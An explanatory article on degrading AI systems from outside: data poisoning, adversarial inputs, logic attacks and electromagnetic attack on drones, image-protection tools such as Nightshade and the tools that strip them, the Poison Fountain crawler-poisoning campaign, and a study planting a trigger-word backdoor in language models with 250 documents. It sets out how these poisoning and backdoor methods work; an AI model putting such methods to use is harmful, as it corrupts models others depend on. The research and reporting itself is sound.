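# Deliberate data poisoning, algorithmic confusion and electromagnetic pulse as countermeasures against AI systems

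## How an AI system can be degraded from outside

An AI countermeasure is a step that an outsider takes to degrade, mislead or disable an AI system. Artists, for example, alter their pictures before posting them so that image generators learn badly from them. Website owners serve junk text to the programs that harvest their pages. Companies plant false data for thieves to find, and armies look for ways to blind each other's drones. A few analysts have asked whether anything could shut down an AI that had escaped human control.

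Three methods recur in efforts to degrade AI systems from outside. Data poisoning puts corrupted examples into a model's training data so that the trained model works badly. Algorithmic confusion gives a trained model an input designed to make it err. Electromagnetic attack disrupts or damages electronics and radio links, using anything from a jammer to a high-altitude nuclear explosion. The methods differ greatly in cost, legality and how much else they damage, mostly because each one affects a different part of the system.

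### What an AI system depends on

Most current AI systems are built with machine learning. To build a system that recognises trucks, engineers show a program many examples instead of writing out rules. The program adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit the examples, and the result is called a model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the life of a predictive model into training, when the model learns from data, and deployment, when it makes predictions about new inputs whose answers it has not been given.

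Suppose a small drone has to find and hit trucks. Similar drones exist. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a cheap Ukrainian drone with a camera and an onboard computer. Its neural network, a model made of many simple connected units, learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. A pilot picks the target, and the computer takes over for the last 500 metres.

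The invented drone's AI model is trained on pictures. Its makers gather footage from their own flights and the open internet, and people mark which frames contain a truck. Such collections can be very large. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that the firm Enabled Intelligence planned to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of film from the war in Ukraine. The drone's makers clean the pictures, keep some back for testing, train the model on the rest and copy it onto a chip in the drone. At each step, they trust the results of the previous one. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, points out that cleaning can hide tampering by removing the oddities that might have revealed it.

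In flight, the drone needs a camera that delivers a usable image, a working chip and a battery to power it. On the way to the target, it may also need satellite navigation and a radio link to its pilot. It no longer needs the pictures it was trained on.

A language model has much the same structure, but it works with text instead of film. Its makers train it on huge, only partly checked collections of web pages, then on smaller sets of example answers, then on people's ratings of its replies. Hershkovitz treats each of these steps as a possible way in for an attacker. In deployment, its input is whatever the user types, plus any pages and documents the system fetches.

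### Where each method acts on the drone

Data poisoning happens before the drone exists. The attacker needs no access to the makers' computers if the makers collect pictures from places where anyone can post. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a thesis by a US Marine Corps officer, examines a very similar case, in which a model learns to recognise military vehicles from openly available images. An opponent could add altered but correctly labelled pictures to those sources, so that a person checking them would notice nothing wrong. The opponent could instead leave the training alone and change the camouflage or outline of the real vehicles.

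A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. A drone with a backdoor might detect every truck except those with a certain mark on the roof. Its makers would probably miss this because their test pictures contain no such mark. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the input in deployment. In the drone example, the attackers would have to poison the training data and also mark the trucks.

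An adversarial input affects a model that has already been trained. It may be a physical object, such as a truck covered in an odd pattern, or a digital image with a perturbation, a small change chosen to alter the model's output. For language models, the usual form is prompt injection, in which someone places text where the model will read it and the model follows that text as an instruction.

Strom illustrates how poisoning and adversarial inputs are related. Each training example is a point on a sheet of paper, with trucks on one side and everything else on the other, and the program draws a line between the two groups. It then classifies any new point by the side on which it falls. An adversarial input is a point that someone has nudged across the line, while poisoning alters the training data so that the program draws the line in a different place.

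Strom also measured the difference in 10,000 trials on simulated data with a simple classifier of this sort. For the same target, the change to a single poisoned training point had to be on average about 165 times as large as the change that made an adversarial input. The gap is large because this classifier relies on averages, so one point has to change enough to shift the average of its whole group. The figure can't be assumed to apply to real drones, because an attacker may be able to plant many examples and the simulated data were points on a plane, which are much simpler than photographs. Still, an attacker who can plant only one example does seem to need a larger change than one who alters the input.

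Electromagnetic methods do not depend on what the model has learned. Jamming uses noise to drown out a radio signal that a drone needs, such as satellite navigation or the pilot's commands. Stronger electromagnetic energy can upset circuits, causing a fault that may clear when the machine restarts, or damage them so that parts must be replaced. A high-power microwave (HPM) weapon does this at a distance with a directed beam of radio energy. A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) is the burst of electromagnetic energy that reaches the ground from a nuclear explosion high above it.

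### Three routes, and a fourth

In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (January 2026), Samuel White, a researcher in international law at the National University of Singapore, lists three ways to counter an AI: data poisoning; logic attacks, which change the algorithm; and "counter-AI adversarials", the adversarial inputs described above, which White compares to camouflage.

In a logic attack, someone gains access to the model or its software and rewrites it, so the drone can misbehave even if its training pictures are clean. Other papers divide these attacks a little differently. Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" for attacks in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters, and list control of the source code as a separate capability. Hershkovitz includes tampering with ready-made models that others then download and build on. White's term covers roughly all of this.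 A logic attack requires access to the model or its code, whereas a data poisoner only has to leave something for the model's makers to collect.

White's three routes all act on information, whether in the training examples, the program or the input. Electromagnetic attack adds a fourth route, through the hardware. A drone with perfect training data, untouched software and a clear view of a truck will still miss if its chip has failed. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform out of their scheme, on the ground that ordinary cybersecurity already covers them. That is reasonable for a guide to machine learning but unhelpful to anyone trying to stop a drone.

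Military planners consider these routes together. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) presents a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, that attacks American AI systems to find their weaknesses. The presentation marks eight points where an opponent could interfere with a military AI system. The first six are the scene that the training data come from, the sensors, the sensor feed, the database, the model itself and the live input. The last two are questioning the model to extract its secrets and showing it a trigger or a deceptive patch. The presentation groups the means of attack into physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare.

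Electronic warfare is on that map because interference can deprive a model of input or distort what it receives. The programme excludes jamming that only cuts a signal, and the map does not cover burnt-out circuits. The map therefore supports the fourth route only as far as jamming, while the case for including physical damage rests on the fact that models run on chips.

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (March 2025) states that most demonstrations of attacks on AI took place in laboratory conditions, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's *SABER* page goes further, describing adversarial attacks on military AI as not "practically demonstrated in operational settings". Jamming is an exception, since it is routine in the war in Ukraine.

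### Questions to put to every case

The methods differ in when they act. Poisoning can take effect years after it is done. The opponent of the truck-hunting drone has to poison the pictures while the makers are still collecting them, perhaps in peacetime, and has to guess which ones they will use. White thinks that both poisoning and logic attacks happen mainly in peacetime, and this is the root of a legal dispute about them. An adversarial input works when the camera captures it, and a jammer works while it transmits.

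Attacks differ in how precisely they can be aimed. Hershkovitz separates untargeted poisoning, which makes a model worse at everything, from targeted poisoning, which produces chosen errors and leaves the rest of its behaviour intact. Targeted poisoning is hard to achieve. In Strom's trials each poisoned point was aimed at a single example, yet the classifier's accuracy fell on average to 77.5 per cent of its earlier level. Aim also depends on what the attacker knows. An attack is called white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system and black-box when the attacker has little or none. Capturing a weapon can move an opponent from black-box towards white-box. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that Ukrainian investigators had found a commercial Nvidia computer in the wreckage, with its object-recognition code unencrypted and readable.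 Electromagnetic weapons require far less knowledge of the model, but they cannot single out the AI from other electronics in their path, and a nuclear pulse can hardly be aimed at all.

Jamming stops affecting a system when the jammer is switched off, and a truck carrying a pattern that confuses a model leaves the model itself unchanged. Data poisoning can last longer. White judges that poisoned data can be very difficult or impossible to remove fully once a model has been trained on them, and Hershkovitz calls the available repairs immature and costly. An owner who kept an older model can go back to it, but only after working out which version was clean. Poisoning can also be hard to recognise, because models fail without an attack when their inputs differ from their training data, a gap that engineers call distribution shift. For example, a drone trained on summer footage may miss trucks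 in snow. Its makers could mistake this failure for sabotage and spend months investigating, or blame the weather when sabotage is the real cause.

Targets can adapt to attacks, and the record is clearest for jamming. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, names electronic warfare as one of the main reasons for putting AI on drones, since the software can carry on if the link to the pilot fails. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that drones recovered near Zaporizhzhia lacked communication antennas, which means there was no pilot's signal to jam. But a drone that flies without its pilot relies more on its camera and its model, and in one of the exercises in Bastian's presentation, attackers manipulate what such a drone senses.

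Developers can defend against adversarial inputs by adding deceptive examples to the training set. Strom's survey of the research found that this stops simple attacks but not more complex ones, and makes the model somewhat less accurate. Vassilev and colleagues explain that nobody should expect a lasting defense soon because common machine-learning methods, unlike much of modern cryptography, have no proof of security, so defenders use whatever seems to work until someone breaks it.

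Countermeasures against AI systems can harm people other than their targets. Militaries and civilians share data, and White worries that data poisoned to mislead one system will end up in others. If a drone that hunts trucks was trained on public photographs, a road-safety camera may have been too. Misleading a weapon is more immediately dangerous, because an armed drone that fails to recognise a truck may strike something else. The Zaporizhzhia drone chose its own target and killed three civilians, apparently without any interference. Microwaves and electromagnetic pulses reach any electronics within range, whoever owns them.

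### Defence, offence and the disputed ground between

Whether an AI countermeasure is defensive or offensive depends on who uses it, against what, and when. A truck crew that paints its own vehicle to fool a drone already tracking it is clearly defending itself. It is hard to say the same of a government that, in peacetime, corrupts footage a neighbour will later use to train its drones, even if that government sincerely expects a war.

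Much of what people do falls in between, such as using Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago that alters an artist's picture so that image generators training on it learn false associations. MediaNama (2024) calls it an offensive tool, in contrast to Glaze, the same team's defensive tool against the copying of an artist's style. But artists who use Nightshade alter only their own work, and it does harm only if a company takes that work for training. Its makers say they aim to raise the cost of training on unlicensed data, not to break models. MediaNama reported that some web users nevertheless thought it "tantamount to a cyberattack". 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"*, relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson on making the company's systems more robust against "this type of abuse", though the spokesperson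 did not address data poisoning directly. The two sides disagree mostly about whether the company did wrong first by taking the picture or the artist did by putting something harmful in it, and less about what the tool does.

The word "countermeasure" can be confusing because it has a narrower meaning in international law. There, a lawful countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that a state may take in response to another state's illegal act, so it requires attribution, meaning that someone must establish who carried out the original operation. "AI countermeasure" is a much broader term that covers measures whether or not they are legal, including an artist's altered picture and a missile-borne jammer.

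In war, it matters whether a countermeasure counts as an attack, because attackers must take care to spare civilians. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary. Kwik, in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, argues that adversarial inputs make it unclear whether the attacker's duties should fall on the user of the AI system or the opponent who misleads it. Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, raises the possibility in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* that one state's automated defences interfere with the AI in an incoming weapon and so cause it to attack civilians. Boothby asks whether international criminal law could sensibly apply to such a case.

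## Poisoned images: Nightshade, Glaze and the tool that removes them

Glaze and Nightshade, the University of Chicago's free programs for artists, are two of the most widely used AI countermeasures. By June 2025 people had downloaded them almost nine million times in total, according to the University of Cambridge. Glaze hides an artist's style, while Nightshade teaches a model the wrong meaning of a word. Researchers elsewhere have since found several ways to undo both.

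### Why artists wanted the tools

An image generator makes pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Companies train these models on very large collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. Anyone with a copy of an open model can fine-tune it, or train it a little further on a few extra pictures, until it imitates a particular illustrator. A single artwork can be enough, according to *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026).

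Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art* reports that Mignon Zakuga, who illustrates book covers and makes art for video games, lost several would-be clients within a year. They dropped off her waiting list and used AI-generated pictures instead, often in a style close to her own. Copyright was little help against the imitation because it protects particular works, not styles.

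Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, had already worked on Fawkes, a tool meant to protect people's photographs from facial recognition. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* recounts how Zhao went to a discussion among artists in 2022 and offered to help. One of his suggestions was a program that would turn art into digital junk once someone scraped it. The artist Karla Ortiz, who would soon sue several AI companies, wanted a tool that would make image generators produce bananas whenever someone put her name in a prompt.

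Glaze came first, in 2023. It adds a perturbation, which the original paper, *Glaze* (2023), calls a cloak, to the artist's picture. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) explains how the program chooses the cloak. Glaze compares the artist's style with those of artists whose work is in the public domain and picks one different enough to protect the picture, but not so different that the changes leave visible marks. It then makes a hidden copy of the picture in that style and adjusts the original until a model's internal representation of it moves towards the copy. A person still sees the artist's own style, but a model fine-tuned on the picture learns a different one.

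In the Chicago team's own evaluation, people judged 96 per cent of imitations successful when the forger worked from unprotected art, compared with 6 per cent when the art was cloaked. Later tests found cloaking much less effective.

### How Nightshade changes a picture

Nightshade followed as a paper in October 2023 and as a free program in January 2024. It uses the same basic method to corrupt the meaning a model learns for a word. If an artist chooses "dog" as the target concept, the program picks an unrelated anchor concept, such as "cat", and has an image generator produce a typical cat. It then looks for a small change to the artist's picture of a dog that makes the model represent it as something like that cat.

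The search is a constrained minimisation, which can be written like this:

minimise D( F(x + δ), F(a) ) over δ, subject to V(x, x + δ) ≤ p

Here x is the artist's picture of a dog, and a is the anchor image, the generated cat. The perturbation δ (delta) is a list of small changes to the pixels, so x + δ is the picture the artist will post. F is the part of the model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, its internal representation. D measures how far apart two such lists are. V measures how different two pictures look to a person, and p is the largest difference the artist will accept.

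The program starts with a tiny perturbation, calculates which small pixel changes would bring the two representations closer, applies them, and repeats. If the visible difference would exceed p, it reduces the changes. A higher p allows larger changes, which usually makes the poison stronger but also makes the picture look more obviously altered. Glaze fits the same formula if a is the restyled copy of the artist's own work.

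This works because most current image generators learn from the compressed representation, not the pixels. During training, the caption "dog" is paired with numbers that resemble those of a cat. After enough such pairs, a request for a dog produces an image with a cat's features. Someone checking the training data would see a picture of a dog with a correct caption. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) calls this a clean-label attack. A dirty-label attack uses an ordinary picture with a false caption, which is much easier to spot.

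### Why a few pictures are enough

An artist could affect a model trained on hundreds of millions of pictures because the poison only has to outweigh the clean examples of one concept, and each concept has few of those. The Chicago team called this concept sparsity and measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a large public collection of captioned pictures. They counted the pictures whose captions named a concept, and separately those whose captions used any closely related term. Both counts were very low compared with the size of the collection.

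Suppose a company trains a model on 100 million pictures, of which 50,000 show dogs. Five hundred poisoned dog pictures would be one in every 200,000 pictures overall, but about one in 100 of the dog pictures. If the company later updates the model with 100,000 new pictures, of which only 50 show dogs, an opponent who adds 100 poisoned dog pictures to that batch would have poisoned two thirds of its dog pictures. Wu and colleagues make the same general point that each retraining gives an opponent a new chance to change a model with a small number of pictures.

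The team first tried the crude method and found that 500 to 1,000 pictures with false captions were enough to corrupt a concept such as "dog". With Nightshade's optimised pictures, fewer than 100 could corrupt a prompt in SDXL, then the newest version of the popular open image generator Stable Diffusion. Nightshade needs fewer pictures because its anchor images are typical, generated cats, so the perturbations push the model in roughly the same direction. Photographs of real cats vary a great deal and pull it in many directions.

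Martin and colleagues note that poisoning "dog" also made the model worse at related words such as "puppy" and "wolf", because a model represents related ideas close together. So a user can't avoid the poison just by choosing a synonym.

When the team poisoned many separate concepts at once, the model stopped producing meaningful pictures even for prompts they hadn't targeted. Researchers call this model implosion. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) gives a mathematical account of it, focused on cross-attention, the mechanism by which a generator connects the words of a prompt to parts of the picture. The paper treats training as aligning two networks of relationships, one among words and one among visual features, and analyses how hard the training data make that alignment. This helps to explain why many small poisonings also damage the results for words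 they weren't aimed at.

### What changed after 2023

The early tests covered models from 2022 and 2023, which usually learned from the captions on web pages. Those captions are often poor. Wu and colleagues, whose team includes Zhao and other Nightshade authors, surveyed 13 well-known generators to see what their makers did afterwards. The makers of ten had published enough about their training data to judge. Every documented model since OpenAI described its method for DALL-E 3 in 2023 had used new captions produced by a vision-language model, a system that reads pictures and writes text about them.

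Machine captions defeat the dirty-label attack, because a captioning model will caption a picture of a cat "cat" even if someone has labelled it "dog". They don't defeat Nightshade, because the model will caption a poisoned picture of a dog "dog", which leaves the poison in place. Another weakness of Nightshade is that calculating its perturbation requires F, the way the model under attack represents pictures. Wu and colleagues concede that a clean-label poison computed for one model will probably have little effect on others. An artist who posts a poisoned picture today therefore has to guess how future models will represent it.

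They responded with a new attack on the captioning model itself. They alter a picture of a statue so that the captioning model writes "cat", and the generator's makers get a false caption from their own software. Because many companies use the same public captioning models, one altered picture could affect several generators. The attack succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time on every captioning model they tried. When they trained three generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX, on the resulting images and captions, between 94 and 99 per cent of the attacks on chosen prompts succeeded. The attack also succeeded in over 73 per cent of attempts on commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft, whose inner workings they could not see.

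These results come from laboratory experiments in which the researchers chose the training data. They show that altered pictures can poison a model, but give little evidence of how many such pictures a real company would collect, keep and train on.

### How LightShed removes the poison

Nightshade's perturbation is hard for a person to see, but software can find it. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, describes a program that does this. The researchers took advantage of the tools being free, which lets anyone run pictures through Nightshade, keep the originals, and collect as many matched clean and poisoned examples as they like.

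LightShed learns from such examples what the perturbations look like. Martin and colleagues describe its main component as an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and normally rebuilds that input from the compressed version. This one learns to rebuild only the perturbation.

LightShed then measures the entropy of the rebuilt pattern, meaning roughly how much varied detail it contains. A clean picture should give an almost blank result. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program classifies the picture as protected. Finally it subtracts the pattern from the picture, leaving something close to the original:

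cleaned picture = posted picture − estimated perturbation

In tests by Foerster and colleagues, LightShed detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures and did not wrongly flag any clean ones. The lack of false alarms matters to a company with a billion pictures, because a false alarm rate of even one per cent would mean throwing away or needlessly altering ten million good ones.

The researchers also found that LightShed generalises across kinds of perturbation, so one trained model can recognise the output of different tools. Martin and colleagues report that it rebuilds perturbations accurately even when an artist has applied more than one protection or moderately processed the picture afterwards. LightShed doesn't work equally well against every tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) ran a user study of Mist, another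 program meant to stop style imitation, and got clearly better results with a general-purpose image generator than with LightShed.

Martin and colleagues also investigated why software so easily finds changes too subtle for the eye. The perturbations are regular and follow the edges and textures of the picture instead of scattering across it like random noise. Using two protections one after the other strengthened the detectable pattern. MediaNama reported that the Chicago team advised artists to use Glaze on every picture they post and offered Nightshade as an optional extra. Artists who use both may therefore make their pictures easier to detect than if they had used only one.

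The LightShed project gives its code only to researchers who ask for it by e-mail. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of its authors, presents the work as a way to help build better protections. Still, the published description is probably enough for a well-funded company to build something similar.

### Simpler ways to clean a picture

A forger can get around these protections without LightShed and with little skill. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth against methods that already existed when those tools came out. The most effective was noisy upscaling. The forger adds a little random noise to the picture, which drowns out the protective pattern, and then runs an ordinary program for enlarging noisy images, which removes the noise and most of the pattern.

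The researchers fine-tuned a model on 18 pictures from each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. Paid raters then chose the better of two imitations, one made from protected art and one from unprotected art. If the protection had no effect, raters would pick the imitation from protected art half the time. After cleaning with noisy upscaling, the median rate at which they did so was above 40 per cent for each of the three protection tools. Imitations of the contemporary artists did no worse than those of the historical ones, although defenders of Glaze had suggested that cleaning worked mainly on artists the model already knew.

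Glaze did poorly even when nobody tried to remove it. With a standard fine-tuning script only slightly different from the one the Chicago team used in its evaluation, raters preferred the imitation from protected art in 30 per cent of comparisons. The team's original results implied at most 10 per cent by the same measure. The raters were not artists, because most artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached didn't want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. But most of the customers an artist stands to lose are not artists either.

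Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which targets these methods but helps only with new pictures. Once someone has downloaded a picture, the artist can't strengthen that copy's protection, while a forger can wait for better software to remove it. Hönig and colleagues regard this as a permanent disadvantage for whoever has to act first.

By 2026 removing these protections had become easier still. Pleimling and colleagues gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators with an instruction such as "Denoise this image", without adapting the generators to any particular protection. This removed the protection across eight case studies and six schemes, which included watermarks and defences against face-swapping as well as protections for art. It beat the specialised removal tool in all four cases where they compared the two. Newer and larger generators did better than old ones.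 The researchers also tried and failed to build protections that resist their method. They think changes to a picture's broad shapes and tones might last longer than changes to fine detail, but trimming 0.7 per cent off the image defeated the one such scheme they examined, a watermark called VINE.

Trainers can also leave the perturbation in the images and train in a way that limits its effect. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion* (2025) proposes a defence for textual inversion, a light form of fine-tuning that teaches a model a new word from a few pictures. The defence compresses the pictures to weaken fine patterns, trains only at the stages where the model works on very noisy versions of them, and makes the model learn only from the relevant part of each picture. Together these steps made textual inversion much more resistant to every poison tested.

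### Protection for a particular picture

Some newer research assumes that protection will be uneven and aims to show artists how well their own work is protected. Kang and colleagues applied six protection methods to 300 artworks, at nine strengths each, and fine-tuned a model on each result. The same method at the same strength protected some pictures well and others hardly at all. Pictures that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others too, so the difficulty depends largely on the picture.

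That regularity makes protection predictable. The tool PATINA applies one short trial protection, measures how existing models respond to it, estimates how well every method and strength would work, and recommends the weakest one that should be enough. The passing mark is the point where human raters thought about half the imitations had lost the style or become unusable. When every picture got the same treatment, 17.8 per cent failed by one measure of style, as did nearly half of the hardest quarter. With PATINA, at the same average visibility, the failure rate fell to 3.8 per cent overall and 3.0 per cent among the hardest quarter.

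All this assumes that the forger doesn't clean the picture first. Against strong purification, few artworks reached the passing mark with any method. PATINA is then most useful for warning artists before they put a picture online. Hönig and colleagues worried that artists who trusted a weak tool would publish work they would otherwise have kept back, and a warning at least addresses that concern.

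### Does poisoning raise costs enough to matter?

Nightshade's makers say on their website that the tool is "unlikely to stay future proof", according to The American Genius. They hoped that the cost it adds to training on unlicensed images would make paying for licences look like a sensible alternative. In *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (2023), Zhao told Axios that the goal was to put a price on behaviour he considers unethical. A tool could do that even if it can be broken.

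A company can use the pictures as they are and risk the damage, or it can check them first. Licences become attractive only if they are cheaper than both options.

Suppose, using invented prices, that checking a picture for Nightshade costs a hundredth of a cent and licensing one costs a cent. For a company with a billion pictures, checking them all would cost 100,000 dollars, while licensing them would cost 10 million, a hundred times as much. If one picture in a thousand is poisoned, the check costs ten cents for each poisoned picture found. Real prices will differ, but the gap is wide enough that poisoning a small share of the world's pictures seems unlikely to close it. A company that already runs a captioning model over every picture can probably afford to run a detector too.

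The cost argument is stronger where cleaning is expensive or makes the pictures less useful. Because of the price, Pleimling and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial image model on only some of their pictures in certain tests, and a company would face the same problem on a far larger scale. Wu and colleagues found that simple transformations such as compression disrupted most of their attacks on captioning models until the team adjusted the attacks. A stronger cleaning method did work, but the cleaned pictures got worse captions, which undermined the reason for using a captioning model. Wu and colleagues expect a cat-and-mouse game that makes training on scraped pictures steadily more expensive. This is the best evidence for the Chicago team's position, although it comes from the team itself.

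A company that detects a poisoned picture can also drop it instead of cleaning it. Dropping one picture in a thousand would hardly affect a general model, and it is less trouble than repairing them. That would be a success for an artist who only wants to be left out of the training data. Nightshade would then work as a request not to train, with a penalty for ignoring it, even though LightShed detects it nearly every time. Accurate detection would even help, because the company could honour the request without losing clean pictures.

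A forger who wants to copy one illustrator can't leave that illustrator's pictures out of the training data, and so has a strong reason to clean them. Cleaning a handful of pictures takes little effort. Zakuga complained about imitations of her style, and the evidence for protection is weakest against this kind of copying.

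## Poisoned web pages: Poison Fountain and the 250-document experiment

Language models learn mostly from text that programs called crawlers collect from the web, so anyone who runs a website can try to feed them bad data. Poison Fountain, the most prominent campaign to do this, helps site owners serve subtly broken code and false text to AI companies' crawlers. Its supporters point to an experiment from October 2025, in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in language models of very different sizes. But the experiment didn't test whether poisoned documents can make models worse in general, which is the campaign's aim.

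### What the campaign asks site owners to do

Poison Fountain came online around the turn of 2026, and the technology news site The Register reported on it on 11 January. According to Futurism's retelling of that report, the people behind it work for major US AI companies, but this claim rests on one unnamed source. In their statement of purpose, they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and write that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The source told The Register that nobody can stop a technology that has already spread worldwide, and called the project a weapon. Its aim goes much further than that of Nightshade's makers, who wanted companies to pay for the pictures they train on.

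To take part, a site owner adds a rule to the software that runs the website. When a request seems to come from an AI crawler, the server fetches a newly generated page from Poison Fountain and serves it as the site's own. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the project in *Anti-AI in the Wild* as part of a survey of online opposition to AI. They found that its developer had published ready-made settings for common server software and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. Each version took effect on every participating site without the owners doing anything.

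This is convenient, but it gives a stranger control over part of the owner's site. A commenter in atomic128's Hacker News thread *Poison Fountain* made this point, warning that owners could end up hosting material that someone else doesn't want to host. Owners would also bear any legal risk.

The rule works only if the server can tell a crawler from a person. Many crawlers identify themselves, but some don't. A 2026 presentation to the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, described a crawler linked to Alibaba's Qwen models that posed as a Chrome browser arriving from Google. A site that poisons only the crawlers that identify themselves will miss disguised ones like this, and it may serve nonsense to its readers if it guesses more aggressively.

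Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026, and three of the researchers checked a sample of 322 by hand. They found at least one defect in 68 per cent, such as a false fact, broken logic or a call to a programming function that doesn't exist. One program had its two branches swapped, so it wrote nothing when there was data to write. A sports report named a made-up baseball team. They found no defects in the remaining third, so those pages are probably harmless as training data.

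There is little evidence that Poison Fountain has spread widely. Zhang and colleagues searched data from the first six months of 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. They found 14 documents from Poison Fountain, all from the project's own address. The one independent site they could check did not appear in the archive. The developer also wrote more than half of the posts on the project's Reddit forum. However, AI companies run their own crawlers and don't publish what they collect, so they could have collected many more of the documents. The researchers didn't train a model on Poison Fountain's output, so they could not say how it would affect one.

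### The 250-document experiment

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute led the experiment. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models are harder to poison. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, poisoning a very large model would take an unrealistic amount of text.

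They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, because earlier research had found that this ratio uses computing power efficiently. The smallest model therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The models went through only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to continue ordinary text.

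The researchers wanted to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text, and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

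To measure success, they gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. If every token had a probability of one in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Fluent text has a lower perplexity than random text. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the writing had visibly broken down.

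The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so their share of the largest model's training data is easy to work out:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

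This is about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data, a share more than 20 times as large, but the attack worked no better.

Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor in Pythia, an existing open model with 6.9 billion parameters, that made it switch from English to German. Success still depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples when they varied the share of poison between 0.1 and 5 per cent. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the German backdoor work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the fine-tuning set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

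In its account of the study, Anthropic cautions that nobody knows whether the result holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviours. Other researchers had already found that backdoors that insert flaws into code or switch off safety training are harder to plant than ones that produce gibberish.

### Why a backdoor isn't general damage

SC Media describes Poison Fountain as inspired by research showing that a small amount of malicious data can significantly impair a model. The 250-document experiment doesn't support the conclusion that thousands of poisoned pages would ruin a model. Souly and colleagues ran one of their backdoored Pythia models through eight standard tests of language and reasoning. Its accuracy differed from the original model's by at most one percentage point, as intended, since a backdoor is meant to stay hidden.

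The likely reason for the difference is competition from clean examples. A made-up trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so the poisoned documents are nearly all the evidence the model has about what should follow it, and adding billions of clean tokens doesn't change that. Broken code, however, competes with thousands of correct programs for every one that swaps its two branches, and a larger training set adds more correct ones. Nightshade relies on the same effect when it targets a single word that few captions contain.

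If that is right, general damage should depend on the share of bad data, and the available evidence suggests that it does. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck* (2025) reports tests of models fine-tuned on mixtures of correct and obviously incorrect code. When 10 per cent of the examples were wrong, 3 per cent of the model's answers had problems. The problem rate rose to only 10 per cent when half the examples were wrong, then to 29 per cent when three quarters were wrong and 49 per cent when nine tenths were.

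These tests didn't cover pretraining, but if the same shares applied there, Poison Fountain would need to poison 10 per cent of a model's training data to cause problems in about 3 per cent of its answers. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 26 billion tokens, or about 15 million documents of the length used in the 250-document experiment. Spoiling a tenth of just the code would take fewer documents, because code is only part of the training data, but still far more than 250.

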